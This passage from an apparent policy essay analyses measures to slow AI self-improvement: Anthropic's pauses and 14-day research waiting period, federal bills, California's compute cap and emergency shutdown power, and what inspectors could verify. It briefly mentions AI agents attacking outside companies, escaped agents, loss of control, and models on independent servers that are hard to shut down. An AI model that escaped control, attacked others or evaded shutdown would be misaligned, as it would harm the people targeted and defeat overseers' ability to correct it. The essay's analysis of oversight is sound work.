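Critics doubt that the pause hurt Anthropic much. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its filing. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Tech Trenches still accepts that the company delayed something, since a false statement in such a filing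 carries legal risk.

### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

Anthropic has also introduced a rule aimed at the improvement loop. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though they may use it for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

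A fixed wait has the greatest effect when research is fastest. Suppose a company uses each new model throughout its work on the next one. If that work takes 26 weeks, a 14-day wait adds 8% to each generation and a 90-day wait adds about half. If AI has shortened the work to four weeks, a 90-day wait makes each generation take more than four times as long. Any fixed wait also rules out the runaway case in Ord's analysis, because the time per generation can't shrink towards zero.

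The real slowdown would be smaller, because the previous model would keep doing research during the wait. The exemption is another weakness. A method that makes a model easier to train on safety data may also make it easier to train on other data, and for now Anthropic decides whether its own research counts as safety research.

This speed limit is one of five principles for federal law in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier more generally. UA.News reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI responded within hours by suggesting flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits would require a reliable measure of abilities beyond the human level, while a waiting period requires only tracking dates and defining a new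 frontier model.

### Whether one company's pause helps

A pause by the leading company delays the best available AI by no more than the company's lead. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks, it still reaches the next level first, six weeks later than planned. If it is only two weeks ahead, a rival gets there first, two weeks later than the leader would have without the pause.

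OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, so Anthropic's delay probably did little to slow frontier AI development. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

A pause can still make the company's own models safer. If staff spend six weeks on containment, the company is less likely to lose control of its models, whatever its rivals do. Better security also makes the parameters harder to steal. But criminals can use models they get from anyone, so one company's pause hardly affects misuse.

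If all the American companies paused together, their lead over China would limit how long the pause could last. Amodei says this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which is less than the one or two years he hopes for. The lead might last longer than it seems, because followers that train on American models' outputs would have fewer new models to learn from.

In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so a domestic slowdown isn't enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If China refused, the group would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

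Paul Christiano argues for slowing down now so that companies and governments can build the security and governance they would need to stop later, when stopping might matter most (Christiano and Wiblin). The length of the delay matters less to his argument than this preparation. A six-week pause could help even if it didn't delay frontier AI at all, since a company that has never held back a training run may not know how to do it in an emergency.

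### The White House accord and talks with China

On 29 September, Donald Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

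Three bills in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models tested and block dangerous ones. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before every release. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

The accord improves oversight at best, and the bills focus on dangerous models more than on the pace of research. A company that had to get approval for each release could still use an unreleased model to build its successor, unless the law also covered internal use.

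The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. Either government could use the channel to warn the other about escaped agents or to explain that an attack wasn't deliberate. The channel doesn't limit research in either country, and an agreement that did would need a way for each side to check that the other was complying.

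### California's proposed cap and shutdown power

California has the most detailed official proposal to limit recursive self-improvement. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. In 2025, he signed a weaker law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents. After AI agents attacked outside companies in 2026, he ordered state agencies to reconsider (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

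Newsom's office published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) on 18 November. Under the framework, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing both during training and before release. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense Anthropic gives the term.

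In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin describes a cap on the share of computing power that companies devote to AI systems doing AI research. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to this research, and the state could limit that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

AI research labour can still grow under a cap on the share of compute a company uses to run AI researchers. Suppose a company uses 30 of its 100 units of compute this way, and the state caps the share at 20%. If the company's total compute then grows 2.5-fold, it may use 50 units, more than before the cap. If better software also lets each unit run three times as many agents, those 50 units do as much work as 150 would have at the start. To have a lasting effect, the state would have to keep lowering the cap or instead limit some measure of the research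 done.

The state could use the shutdown power if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the company hadn't acted. An order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. The power works best on models in a developer's own data centres. According to the newspaper Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. So a shutdown order could stop a company's own agents, but not copies of an open-weight model.

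None of these proposals is law yet. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has promised to act quickly, but Wiblin points out that Becerra did not include the cap on self-improvement when he listed what he supported.

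A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, which would be too late if full recursive self-improvement begins in the summer of 2027, as Wiblin thinks it could. An urgency law would take effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin also expects companies to challenge the rules as violations of free speech or due process, or as an attempt to regulate beyond the state's borders.

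### Which link each measure acts on

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "High" level | Met by GPT-6.2 Astra | Spread, through protection against theft |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level | Not declared met | Research speed |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Not declared met | Oversight |
| Pretraining delays | Under way at Anthropic | Research speed, and time for oversight |
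| Hold on releases | Under way at Anthropic | Spread |
| Waiting period | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 proposed | Research speed and oversight |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Oversight |
| California's compute cap | Proposed | Research speed |
| California's shutdown power | Proposed | Oversight |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed | Oversight across borders |

No measure in the table directly affects the cost of AI. A company that delays pretraining can keep making its existing models cheaper to run, and the cheapest dangerous ability may be one that already exists. A cap on AI-run research would also slow those savings, but only at the companies it covers. Holding back a release delays an ability's spread but can make the eventual fall in price more sudden.

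### What inspectors could check

A rule about the speed of research works only if someone can measure that speed. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for three kinds of data that would also help an inspector: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide research spending among people, data and different uses of compute, and how much AI contributes to technical advances.

Spending is the easiest thing to check. An inspector could compare a company's report with its payroll, cloud bills and records of which programs ran on which chips. Deciding what counts as AI research is harder. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to get around the rule. The same agent may also fix a product and a training program on the same day.

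An inspector could check efficiency by asking a company to train a small model to the same level of error every quarter and record how much compute it needed. The test is simple to repeat, but efficiency has historically grown more slowly at small scales, so it could miss progress on large models. Under a speed limit, the company would also have a reason to leave out its best methods so that its research looked slower.

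OpenAI has suggested a related measure, perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. OpenAI released pretraining measurements in November that track perplexity, and it asked other companies to publish theirs, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. Perplexity falls with better methods but also with more compute, so an inspector would need the compute figures too. It does not capture improvements made after pretraining.

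AI's contribution is the hardest to verify, and it comes closest to what a limit on recursive self-improvement is meant to control. Anthropic's index relies on ratings from the company's own models. An outside team could instead randomly sample recent improvements and trace who suggested each one, who ran the tests and who decided to use it. People would still disagree about how to divide the credit between people and AI.

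All of this requires access that a company can't withdraw when it dislikes the findings. Anthropic could redact METR's findings, and METR thought the company's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL. Outsiders could not have learned METR's view from the risk report alone. Under the California plan, licensed evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings.

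Even then, an evaluator might go easy on a company that pays it. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies. The report suggests that officials could assign evaluators to companies, but there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth.

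A rule that delays training runs is hard to verify, because nobody can prove when a company would otherwise have started one. A 60-day wait before using a new model for research is easier to verify, because an embedded evaluator with access to the logs could see when the model finished training and whether anyone used it for research during that time. Across borders, large training runs are probably easier to detect than AI-run research, because agents doing research use the same kinds of chips as an ordinary commercial service.

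### What slowing down could cost

Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay could lead to a great many deaths. The harm would be smaller where clinical trials or factories were already holding medicine back, and people could still use existing models during a pause. A six-week delay is well worth accepting for a real improvement in safety. The many years that Lifland wants would do far more harm, and the case for them depends on a high estimate of the risk.

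Rules could also give an advantage to less careful developers. A voluntary pause slows only the company that adopts it, so the most cautious company falls behind first. This is a good argument for a law that binds every frontier company at once, and Amodei makes this argument. It is also an argument against a strict national law without foreign agreement, if the law delays the country's companies for longer than their lead over foreign rivals.

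The objection about control is harder to answer. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could stop it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out everyone else. The California plan includes court review and limits on emergency orders, which would partly protect against abuse by officials.

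Neither would prevent power from building up inside a company that doesn't release its best model but keeps using it internally. A waiting period on research use avoids this problem because it also keeps the newest model from the company's own capability researchers.
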